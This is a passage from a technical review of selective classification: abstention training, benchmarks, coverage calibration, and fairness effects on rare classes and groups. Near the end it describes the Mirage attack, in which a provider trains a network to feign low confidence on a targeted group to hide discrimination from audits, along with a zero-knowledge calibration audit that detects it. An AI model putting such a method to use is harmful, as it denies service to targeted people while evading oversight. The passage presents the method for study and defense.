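On ImageNet-100, the entropy term lowered the error by 3% at full coverage and by 22% at 0.7 coverage, which suggests that it also improved the ranking. But with the learned abstention score, it lowered the error at 0.7 coverage only from 2.71% to 2.61%.

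### Why a selection head learns little from training losses

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of SelectiveNet's selection head to a problem raised earlier. Once a network has learned nearly all its training labels, its training losses are a poor guide to which images would be hard to classify if they were new.

Their remedy is to tie the head to the softmax response during training. If $g$ is the selection score, they add the penalty

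$$\mu\,\big(g - (\max_k p_k)^\gamma\big)^2$$

to SelectiveNet's selective loss. The weight $\mu$ sets its strength, and the power $\gamma$ sets how quickly the desired score falls as confidence falls. For an image with a softmax response of .6, the desired score is .77 with $\gamma = 0.5$, .60 with $\gamma = 1$ and .28 with $\gamma = 2.5$. The penalty also acts on the classifier, because it pulls the largest class probability towards the selection score.

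The new penalty can help even though the softmax response adds no information to the loss when a training answer is right, since the cross-entropy is then $-\log \max_k p_k$. SelectiveNet's loss keeps pushing a score up or down, with nothing to stop it at an intermediate value. The penalty gives each example its own target score, such as .95 for one and .99 for another, so the head can learn a finer ranking.

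The table gives selective error in percent on ImageNet-100, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, SR | SYNC, own | SYNC, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21.07 | 21.07 | 20.19 | 20.19 |
| 0.9 | 16.27 | 15.69 | 14.79 | 15.17 |
| 0.7 | 8.27 | 8.45 | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| 0.5 | 5.51 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
| 0.2 | 4.37 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

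The new head does better than softmax response on the same network at coverages from 0.9 down to 0.2, which is the strongest evidence that a learned selection score can be worth keeping. But at the two lowest coverages, SelectiveNet with softmax response has the lowest error of all.

Mishra and colleagues also counted how often each network answered or abstained on ImageNet-100, and whether its prediction was right or wrong in each case, at a coverage of 0.7. SelectiveNet answered 5.44% of all images wrongly and abstained on another 14.42% that it would have got wrong. The figures for SYNC were 4.99% and 14.84%. Both networks would therefore have made mistakes on about 19.8% of images at full coverage, so the improvement in this comparison came almost entirely from better choices about which images to answer.

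On CIFAR-100, at a coverage of 0.7, softmax response had a lower error than the head for all three values of $\gamma$ tested. With $\gamma = 2.5$, the error was 8.1% for softmax response and 14.0% for the head.

The comparison also omits the most important baseline, an ordinary network with a threshold, because it gives the ordinary network's error only at full coverage. The ImageNet-100 networks were much less accurate than those of Feng and colleagues. Deep Gamblers did particularly badly. With its own score, its error stayed near 19% as coverage fell from 0.8 to 0.2, whereas in Feng and colleagues' experiments it dropped from 5.2% to 1.0% over the same range. A well-tuned ordinary network with a threshold might match or beat SYNC.

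### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. They tested SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, and versions of SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training with softmax response, the entropy term or both. They also tested ordinary networks with softmax response, and ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks.

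They split each dataset at random into 60% for training, 10% for calibration, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They tested seven coverage targets from 0.70 to 0.99, and resampled each test set 100 times to see how much the results varied.

Error rates are hard to compare across datasets, so the comparison uses relative error, which is a method's selective error divided by the error of always guessing the most common class on the same answered inputs. If the classifier gets 9% wrong and guessing gets 30% wrong, the relative error is 0.3. The table gives mean relative errors for the two best and two worst methods on each kind of task.

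| Method | Two classes, 0.99 | Two classes, 0.70 | More classes, 0.99 | More classes, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Ordinary network, softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| Second model, trained on the ranking (SELE) | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Second model, trained on the loss (REG) | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

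The two best methods use no abstention training. On average over these datasets, self-adaptive training with softmax response did not beat an ordinary network that also used softmax response, which suggests that abstention training does not generally produce better classifiers.

At each coverage, the differences among the top 8 to 14 methods were small and not statistically significant, though the ensemble always had the best average rank. Resampling a test set doesn't show how much a method's results vary between training runs, so the exact order within this top group means little.

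SELE and REG, two methods from Franc and colleagues, estimate the conditional risk with a second model. They did badly partly because they reserve half of the training data for that model, leaving less for the classifier. This explains their high errors at a coverage of 0.99, where they answer almost everything. But with more than two classes, REG's relative error was no lower at 0.70 than at 0.99, so its ranking was also poor.

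Pugnana and colleagues also reversed the problem by limiting the error and measuring coverage. Under the strictest limit, a tenth of the error of always guessing the most common class, the two methods with the highest coverage both used softmax response. An ordinary classifier covered 56% of inputs, and the ensemble covered 48%. The ordinary classifier set its threshold by cross-validation, which avoids reserving data for calibration.

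### Five sources of the remaining error

A more accurate classifier has a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve even when it and a less accurate one rank their answers equally well, so the area can't show which method ranks better. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give, which leaves the excess area.

Rabanser and Papernot look at the same difference at each coverage. Their selective-classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, is the accuracy of a perfect ranking at coverage $c$ minus the classifier's actual accuracy. Averaging it over all coverages gives the excess area. They bound the gap measured on a test set by five terms:

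$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- Bayes noise is the error that even the Bayes classifier would make on the answered inputs.
- Approximation error measures how far the classifier is from the Bayes classifier on those inputs.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the selection score picks inputs with a lower chance of a correct answer than others it leaves out.
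- Statistical noise comes from the limited size of the test set and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- The last term covers practical problems, mainly incomplete training and differences between training data and new inputs.

An example shows why a large gap doesn't always mean a bad selection score. Suppose a classifier is always right on half of its inputs and right 60% of the time on the other half, where the labels are partly random. Its accuracy is 80%, so a perfect ranking would give no mistakes at a coverage of 0.8. But no score can predict random labels. The best possible score answers all the easy inputs and fills the remaining 0.3 with hard ones, which gives a selective error of

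$$\frac{0.3 \times 40\%}{0.8} = 15\%.$$

A score that abstains at random would give 20%. The gap would then be 20 points, but a better score could remove only 5 of them. The terms in the bound also overlap. Here, Bayes noise is 20 points and ranking error is 5, which add up to more than the gap, so the bound doesn't divide it into exact shares.

Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap grew when labels were noisier and when the test images differed more from the training images. Network size and noise had similar effects in Gemma 3, a language model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The excess area was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

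### Why rescaling confidence barely changes the ranking

Developers often correct overconfident networks with temperature scaling, which divides all raw outputs by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With two classes, this can't change which inputs a classifier answers at a fixed coverage. The softmax response is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the larger raw output minus the smaller. It increases with $m$ at any temperature, so the inputs keep the same confidence ranking.

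With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their softmax responses are .576 and .512 at $T = 1$, but .411 and .428 at $T = 3$, so the order reverses. In the first input, two classes score moderately below the top class, while in the second, one scores just below it and the other far below. A high temperature gives the lower-scoring classes more weight.

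Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are rare. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but barely changed the excess area. Self-adaptive training reduced the area slightly, though less than the five-network ensemble described earlier did. On MMLU and a set of science questions, temperature scaling again failed to narrow the gap for Gemma 3, but an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies narrowed it.

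They also tested whether the network's own features could provide a better ranking. They trained a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes, using a fifth of the training data, which they had held out from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the second network added little to the information in the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, it revealed much more room for improvement in ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but very little in ensembles.

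This supports Mishra and colleagues' diagnosis, because a model can learn to predict mistakes when it sees examples that the classifier has not memorized. Holding back those examples leaves less data for training the classifier, which was a drawback of SELE and REG in the benchmark.

### Better scores for a finished network

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, improved the ranking without retraining the classifier, so none of their gains can come from better answers. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

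$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{right}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ describes how inputs are distributed when the classifier answers correctly and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ how they are distributed when it doesn't. This gives the same order as ranking by the true chance of error, so softmax response is optimal when the network's probabilities are accurate.

Heng and Soh consider two alternative scores for networks whose probabilities are less accurate. The first is the margin between the two largest raw outputs. The second compares an input's features with those of labeled examples, and is high when the nearest examples the network classified correctly are closer than the nearest ones it misclassified.

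The table gives the selective error averaged over all coverages, in percent. CLIP matches images with text, and this version classified ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. EVA is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and DistilBERT is a small language model that predicted ratings from Amazon reviews.

| Selection score | CLIP, ImageNet | EVA, ImageNet | DistilBERT, reviews |
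|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 9.1 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Margin | 4.8 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Distance to right and wrong examples | 4.6 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| Margin and distance combined | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.0 |

The combined score cuts the average error by more than half on CLIP and by about 30% on EVA, but makes almost no difference on the reviews. The margin alone provides most of the improvement on images and requires no additional data.

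The margin result also limits the conclusion about temperature scaling. As $T$ approaches zero, the strongest rival class outweighs the other rivals, so softmax response ranks inputs in the same order as the margin. A low enough temperature would therefore have reordered the inputs for CLIP and EVA, producing much of the same gain. Temperatures that make probabilities accurate usually change the ranking little, but the best temperature for ranking may be very different.

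The distance score needs labeled examples that the classifier gets wrong. CLIP misclassifies about 20% of ImageNet images, so there are plenty. A network that has memorized its training set would misclassify hardly any of it, so its developers would need separate labeled data, though perhaps not much. On CLIP, the combined score did as well as the margin alone with 0.1% of the labeled images, about one per class, and slightly better with 1%.

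### Training for a better ranking

Wu and colleagues instead changed the training, but without adding a selection head or an abstention class. Their method compares examples that the network has assigned to the same class, and pulls each example's features towards those of correctly classified examples and away from those of misclassified ones. Examples with a higher softmax response have more influence. The trained network abstains when its softmax response is low.

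On ImageNet, the method had a lower error than self-adaptive training with softmax response and the entropy term at every coverage except 0.1. It was also about one percentage point more accurate at full coverage, so its advantage could have come from accuracy alone. To test this, Wu and colleagues also evaluated a network from earlier in training, when it was about as accurate as the competing method. The table gives the errors in percent.

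| Coverage | Self-adaptive, SR with entropy | New method | New method, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27.27 | 26.26 | 27.31 |
| 0.8 | 16.83 | 15.76 | 16.78 |
| 0.5 | 5.57 | 4.79 | 5.33 |
| 0.4 | 3.77 | 2.95 | 3.35 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.23 |

At a coverage of 0.8, matching the accuracy removes nearly all of the advantage. At 0.5, about 30% of it remains, and at 0.4, about half. Better accuracy therefore explains most of the gain at high coverage, while better ranking matters more when the network answers fewer inputs. Few other studies include this control, so it is hard to say how much of their gains came from ranking.

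### How much of the case for joint training survives

The experiments give little evidence that a network benefits from a coverage target in its loss. Of the three methods Feng and colleagues tested, only SelectiveNet has such a target, but with softmax response at a coverage of 0.8, its error was 4.47%, compared with 4.52% for Deep Gamblers and 4.46% for self-adaptive training. This fits the earlier finding on CIFAR-10 that a SelectiveNet trained for one coverage often does as well at a nearby coverage.

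A more modest claim is that a network improves when its loss lets it abstain on hard examples during training. The ImageNet-100 results support this, but the benchmark suggests that most datasets don't benefit. Where this training does help, an ensemble or Wu and colleagues' method may help as much or more.

Learned selection scores still have some uses, most clearly in regression, where softmax response isn't available. In classification, the results for CelebA and SYNC show that a learned score sometimes outperforms softmax response, but they can't be used to predict reliably when it will.

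*COVER* (2026) takes an already trained sleep-stage classifier and separately trains a score to accept as many of its answers as possible at one target risk. The paper accepts Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the gains of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers come mainly from the classifier. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses softmax response, rather than a learned score, to decide which cervical cell images to refer.

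A more direct way to test whether SelectiveNet's target helps its classifier would be to take a SelectiveNet trained with a coverage target of 100%, rank its answers by softmax response and measure its error at 80% coverage. If the error were close to 4.47%, the gain over an ordinary network would come from the additional head and other training details, not from the target. Feng and colleagues trained such a network, but their tables give its error only at full coverage.

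## Does the network answer the promised fraction, and whom does it refuse?

If the threshold is set on a fresh calibration set and new inputs resemble that set, coverage is usually within a few percentage points of the target. Abstentions are usually concentrated in rare classes, and abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups of people.

### Missed targets

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured coverage on the CIFAR-10 test images before correcting any thresholds. SelectiveNet answered when its selection score was above 0.5. For softmax response, they set the threshold on the training images.

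| Target | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.2% | 77.3% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| 85% | 72.1% | 85.3% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 87.7% |
| 95% | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| Average miss | 12.0 points | 3.6 points |

Softmax response answers a smaller fraction of images than promised at every coverage target because networks are more confident on their training images, so fewer new images reach the threshold.

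SelectiveNet's coverage falls short of high targets and exceeds low ones. Raising the target by 25 points raises coverage by only 14. Geifman and El-Yaniv attribute the misses to the high capacity of neural networks, which lets them satisfy a constraint on the training data without satisfying it on other data. That could explain the shortfalls, but the excess may have another cause. SelectiveNet's loss controls the average score, while coverage in use depends on how many scores exceed 0.5. If 77% of images score 0.85 and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.70 but the network answers 77%. The published coverages are for test images only, so they aren't enough to confirm this.

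### Setting the threshold on fresh data

Applying the standard recipe's percentile rule to a separate calibration set fixes both methods. The rule needs no labels, so a bank could use last month's applications without waiting to see who repays.

With $n$ calibration inputs, coverage is within $\varepsilon$ of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

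For $n = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 26,500 inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv derive the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent yes-or-no outcomes can stray from its expected value:

$$\Pr(\text{miss} > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, so the bound as printed is always above 1 and gives no information, but the formula for $\varepsilon$ is correct.

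Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold chosen in advance, but here the calibration scores determine the threshold. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Rabanser and Papernot recommend for setting cautious thresholds, covers all thresholds at once and gives the same formula.

The margin is usually wider than necessary. At a target of 0.7 with 5,000 inputs, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points, so 99% of calibration sets would give coverage within 1.7 points of the target. A user who needs at least 70% coverage can aim for 72.5%, which is enough with 99% probability even by the wider margin.

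A bank also has to allow for ordinary day-to-day variation. With 1,000 applications a day and a perfect threshold, it refers 300 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Reviewers who can handle only 300 a day will fall behind on many days, so the bank needs some spare capacity or a slightly higher coverage target.

### How often 18 methods met their targets

In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out data or by cross-validation, then checked coverage on resampled test sets. They counted a target as missed only if coverage fell below it by more than a given tolerance.

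| Tolerance | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% to 57% of the time, depending on the method | About 50% to 75% of the time |
| 1 point | 89% for the best method | – |
| 2 points | 98% for the best method | Always, for four methods |
| 5 points | Always, for two methods | Always, for all but two methods |

Even with an accurate threshold, coverage falls slightly below the target about half the time by chance. A success rate near 50% is therefore no cause for concern when any shortfall counts as a failure. Shortfalls of more than 10 percentage points were rare.

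Some of the larger misses probably come from small calibration sets. The smallest dataset, BreastMNIST, had 468 training images and therefore about 78 for calibration. At a target of 0.7, chance alone would give coverage a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The differences between methods were noticeable only at very small tolerances, so a developer who wants accurate coverage gains more from extra calibration data than from a different training method.

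The benchmark split its data at random, so the calibration and test inputs were alike. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) split its data by date where possible, as a bank has to. On LendingClub, a set of 1.8 million loans, the misses were much larger than in the benchmark. At a target of 75%, an ordinary classifier with a threshold on its confidence answered 85% of the test loans, and SelectiveNet answered 88%. With more than 400,000 test loans, chance can't explain misses this large, so the later loans probably differed from the earlier ones.

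At every target from 0.75 to 0.99, self-adaptive training answered only 7% of the same loans, which suggests a different problem. If most inputs have the same score, a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Answering a random share of the tied inputs, as the optimal rule does, would fix the coverage but not the poor ranking.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Pugnana and colleagues also tested 16 of the methods on images made of random pixels. An ideal classifier would abstain on all of them, but no method did so on every dataset. On SVHN, most methods abstained on nearly all the random images at the five lowest targets. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells, most methods answered nearly all the random images at every target.

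The best method trained ten networks and abstained when the entropy of their outputs was high. Averaged over 20 datasets, it still answered 15% of the random images at a coverage target of 0.7 and 46% at a target of 0.99. The same kind of ensemble using softmax response instead of entropy answered 22% and 70% at those targets.

Softmax only compares the classes with one another. If random pixels produce a large raw output for one class, that class gets a high probability, even though the image resembles none of the classes. The calibration set contains no such images, so it provides no information about how they score.

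Random pixels are an extreme case, and a separate check could easily catch them. Pugnana and colleagues describe several ways to detect novel inputs, such as estimating how common similar inputs were in training, or training a model to recognize the region the training data came from. A system that needs protection from both ambiguous and novel inputs may therefore need a separate test for each.

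### Holding the threshold or holding the fraction

More often, the inputs stay familiar but their mix changes, as in the earlier example of the bank in a recession. If the bank keeps its old threshold, it sends more applications to reviewers, but if it resets the threshold to restore the old coverage, it makes more mistakes.

Suppose 70% of a bank's applications are clear and 30% are borderline, and the network has a 5% chance of error on each clear application and a 25% chance on each borderline one. The bank sets the threshold between these two error rates, so the network answers the clear applications and refuses the borderline ones. If a recession then makes half of all applications borderline, the same threshold gives 50% coverage instead of 70%.

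| Policy | Coverage | Referrals per 1,000 | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 70% | 300 | 5.0% |
| Same threshold | 50% | 500 | 5.0% |
| Same coverage | 70% | 300 | 10.7% |

The bank can detect the extra referrals by counting them, but it needs the correct answers to detect the extra mistakes, and those may arrive years later.

Keeping the same threshold protects accuracy only if the network is still wrong as often as before on inputs with a given score. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this condition fails, using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fall outside the tasks the assistant supports. By default, they aimed for 90% of the answers given to be correct. When unsupported requests rose to 30% of the total, only 75% of the answers given with an old threshold were correct.

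To fix this, they gave more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that had become more common. With exact weights, 94% of answers were correct, but coverage fell to 46%. With estimated weights, coverage was higher, but a smaller share of answers was correct.

Priye and colleagues also simulated a change in which the requests looked the same but the outcomes differed. Weighting doesn't help here because there is no change in the inputs to measure. At a severity of 5%, setting a new threshold with fresh labels restored precision to 91% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on every request. Monitoring was also slow, catching only 11.3% of such changes within 2,000 checks at a severity of 2.5%.

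The statistical tests that Rabanser and Papernot recommend for detecting a change in the inputs miss the same problem. Heng and Soh call even ordinary changes in the inputs an underexplored problem for classifiers that abstain. A bank that resets its threshold every week to hold coverage at 70% should also have people check a random sample of the classifier's answers, because errors can rise while coverage stays stable.

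### Why rare classes get fewer answers

Pugnana and colleagues studied seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data. They divided the rarer class's share of the answered inputs by its share of all inputs, so a ratio of 1 means the class is equally common in both.

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did worst. SelectiveNet's ratio was 0.95 at a coverage target of 0.99. At a target of 0.7, its ratio was 0.375 and Deep Gamblers' was 0.41. Eleven of the 18 methods had ratios below 0.5 at that target.

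To see what 0.375 means, suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants will default. The 700 answered applications would include about 53 of them instead of 140. The classifier would answer 81% of the applicants who will repay and 26% of those who won't. Almost half of the 300 applications sent to reviewers would come from people who will default.

In a two-class task, softmax response measures confidence as the larger of the two predicted probabilities. An applicant with a 10% predicted chance of default scores .90, and one with a 60% chance scores .60. When defaults are rare, the classifier predicts a very low chance of default for many applicants and a very high chance for few, so most of its confident answers are "will repay".

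If the only aim is to reduce errors, referring the second applicant is right, because the network's answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. The bank may even prefer to have people review likely defaults. But Pugnana and colleagues warn that reviewers may start to treat a referral as a sign of a bad applicant, which would be unfair to applicants who were merely hard to classify.

Two methods by Pugnana and Ruggieri kept the ratio of actual to target coverage close to 1. At a target of 0.7, the ratio was 0.997 for AUCROSS and 1.05 for PLUGINAUC. Both methods abstain on a band of scores where the two classes are most mixed. They do this to improve the AUC, which is the probability that a random member of the rarer class scores higher than a random member of the other class.

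Pugnana and Ruggieri worked out which removals raise the AUC. Suppose the AUC is 0.9 and 20% of applicants default. Removing a defaulter helps if their score, the predicted chance of default, is in the lowest 72% of all scores, since $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Removing someone who repaid helps if fewer than about 90% of the defaulters scored higher. These two limits define a band of scores. AUCROSS centres its abstentions on the middle of this band and abstains on enough applicants to meet the coverage target. The band depends on how applicants rank, so it doesn't have to surround a probability of 0.5, and the classifier can answer "will default" more often.

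On GiveMe, a set of credit records with 6.7% in the rarer class, lowering the coverage target from 0.99 to 0.75 raised AUCROSS's AUC on the answered inputs from 0.87 to 0.90. With an ordinary confidence threshold, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.74. But both AUC methods were less accurate on the inputs they answered, so a user has to decide whether a balanced set of answers is worth the additional mistakes.

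### Wider gaps between groups

A network can treat classes equally and still treat groups of people unequally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading clue often goes with the correct label. In chest X-rays, for instance, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube as treatment. A network can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. A diagnosis matters most for these patients, since they may not have been treated yet.

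Jones and colleagues formed groups by combining the label with the clue, then lowered the coverage of ordinary networks by setting a threshold on softmax response. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The table shows the results for the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

| Dataset | Task | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in photographs | Falls |
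| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Rises slowly |

The accuracy gap between groups widened even on MultiNLI. As coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave results similar to those of softmax response.

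To explain this, Jones and colleagues give every answer a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes answers whose signed confidence is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the signed confidence in each of three groups is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Mean signed confidence | Accuracy at full coverage | Share answered | Accuracy on answers |
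|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In group A, nearly all the confident answers are right, so the threshold removes most of the mistakes. In group C, most of the confident answers are wrong, so abstaining lowers accuracy. Accuracy in group B improves, but by less than in group A, and the classifier also answers fewer of group B's members. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise.

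They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores groups when choosing which answers to keep. The worst group did better under the hypothetical classifier. For a real classifier to do at least as well for that group at every threshold, it must satisfy

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{e_{\text{others}}}{e_{\text{worst}}},$$

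where $e$ is a group's error rate at full coverage and $f(0)$ is the density of its answers at zero confidence, where abstention begins. If groups A and B were the only two, the error ratio would be $0.16/0.40 = 0.40$ and the density ratio would be 0.63, so the condition fails. The larger the initial gap in accuracy, the harder the condition is to meet.

### Reducing the gap

Making accuracy more equal across groups before adding abstention may help. Jones and colleagues trained networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest loss among the groups. The groups then started with similar accuracies, and the worst group's accuracy rose as coverage fell. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO requires group labels for training examples but not for new inputs.

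A developer who knows the group of each new input could instead set a separate threshold for each group. Equalizing coverage requires only enough unlabeled inputs from every group. Guaranteeing each group's accuracy takes far more data, as Priye and colleagues calculated. Suppose a developer wants to certify that at least 90% of answers are correct, with at most a 5% risk of any false certificate. If the true error rate is 5%, the developer needs 179 labeled answers to have an 80% chance of certifying a single group. With 50 groups, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 needs 13,407. Merging groups reduces the number of labeled answers needed but can hide the differences the developer wanted to measure.

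Even if the network were equally accurate across groups, people in some groups could have to wait for a human decision more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can add to existing disparities. Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal coverage for future work.

Abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result that some fairness criteria can't always be met by a classifier that must answer every input, and a 2024 method that balances abstentions across groups. It argues that such methods usually check only broad groups and can still treat small subgroups unfairly. Its own method uses evidence from the broader groups containing a small subgroup, instead of abstaining merely because the subgroup is small.

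### Abstaining on purpose

A dishonest provider could use abstention to avoid serving people it doesn't want. For example, a lender that would risk an investigation by openly rejecting a group could instead label the group's applications "uncertain", send them into a slow review, and hope the applicants give up.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed how to train a network to do this. Their attack, Mirage, uses ordinary cross-entropy for everyone outside the targeted group. Inside it, the loss pulls the class probabilities towards a nearly even split that still slightly favors the correct class. With $C$ classes, the correct class gets

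$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and each of the others gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, these are .6 and .4. The network still gives the correct answer, but a threshold of .7 would withhold it.

The table shows results on four datasets. The last column gives the gap between accuracy and confidence among all answers whose confidence is close to the attack's target.

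| Dataset | Targeted group | Share of data | Group accuracy before | Group accuracy after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 58 points |
| UTKFace | White men | 22.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 33 points |
| Credit | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 11 points |
| Adult | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 9 points |

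An audit of accuracy would not detect that a group's answers were withheld, and an audit of coverage might not either. The group in the Credit data makes up only 2.2% of applicants, so withholding all its answers changes coverage by less than the 2.3-point margin calculated above. If the lender sets its threshold by percentile, coverage doesn't change at all, because the network answers other applicants instead.

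The attack is visible in the network's calibration. A well-calibrated network is right about 60% of the time on inputs with a confidence of about .6. After the attack, these inputs include many people for whom the network is nearly always right, so its accuracy exceeds its confidence. The gap is smaller on Credit than on CIFAR-100, probably in part because Credit has more genuinely uncertain inputs at the targeted confidence level.

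Rabanser and colleagues' defense has an auditor measure this gap on a reference dataset. The provider may want to keep its network secret, and the auditor needs to know that the reported confidences are real. They solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The provider commits to one network, so that it can't substitute another during the audit.
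2. It proves that the confidences for the reference data came from that network.
3. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and proves that the gap in every bin is below a public limit.

The auditor learns only whether the network passed. Proving that the network really produced the outputs would not be enough, because a network trained with Mirage does produce low confidence.

The proofs took 0.42 seconds per person on Credit and 0.73 on Adult. For the large image network used on UTKFace, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per face, or almost four days for 1,000 faces.

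The audit works only if the reference data includes enough of the targeted people. A random sample of 1,000 people from the Credit data would contain about 22 of them, and detection got worse as the researchers removed targeted people from the reference set. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a group should therefore collect extra examples from it. A provider can make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but this makes it harder to separate the targeted people from everyone else.

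Networks can be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit justifies an investigation but doesn't prove intent. Outsiders can also misuse abstention. Rabanser and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which tampered training data makes a classifier abstain on many inputs, so its owner has to pay people to review them.

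## What goes wrong when models are chosen by how they abstain on validation data?

The selected model usually performs better on the validation data than it will in use. Once a classifier abstains on its hardest inputs, few mistakes are left to compare, so chance decides many close comparisons. A model can also be selected because it answers fewer inputs, or because the validation data lack the cases that will cause problems later.

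### Where the choices enter

Before anyone uses a selective classifier, its developers choose a method, training settings such as the learning rate, a checkpoint, a threshold and often a random seed. They usually choose by comparing scores on held-out data, and there can be many candidates. Gangrade and colleagues, for example, combined 30 values of $\mu$ with 100 thresholds, giving 3,000 candidates.

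*ASPEST* (2023) reports that even successive checkpoints of a single training run varied in accuracy, quality of confidence scores and performance with abstention when tested on data unlike the training data. The last checkpoint was not necessarily the best on any of these measures, and combining several checkpoints could do better than using the last one alone.

Two published rules choose the model with the highest validation accuracy among those whose coverage is close to the target. Barnes and Barnes stopped training a controlled abstention network after 30 epochs without improvement in validation accuracy, then chose from the epochs in which the validation abstention rate was within 0.1 of the setpoint. For their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings and chose from those within 0.05 of the target coverage.

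### Too few mistakes to compare

Suppose a developer has 5,000 validation images and a coverage target of 0.80, so each candidate answers 4,000. At SelectiveNet's CIFAR-10 error of 0.86%, a candidate gets about 34 of them wrong. The standard error of that error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0086 \times 0.9914}{4000}} \approx 0.15 \text{ percentage points}.$$

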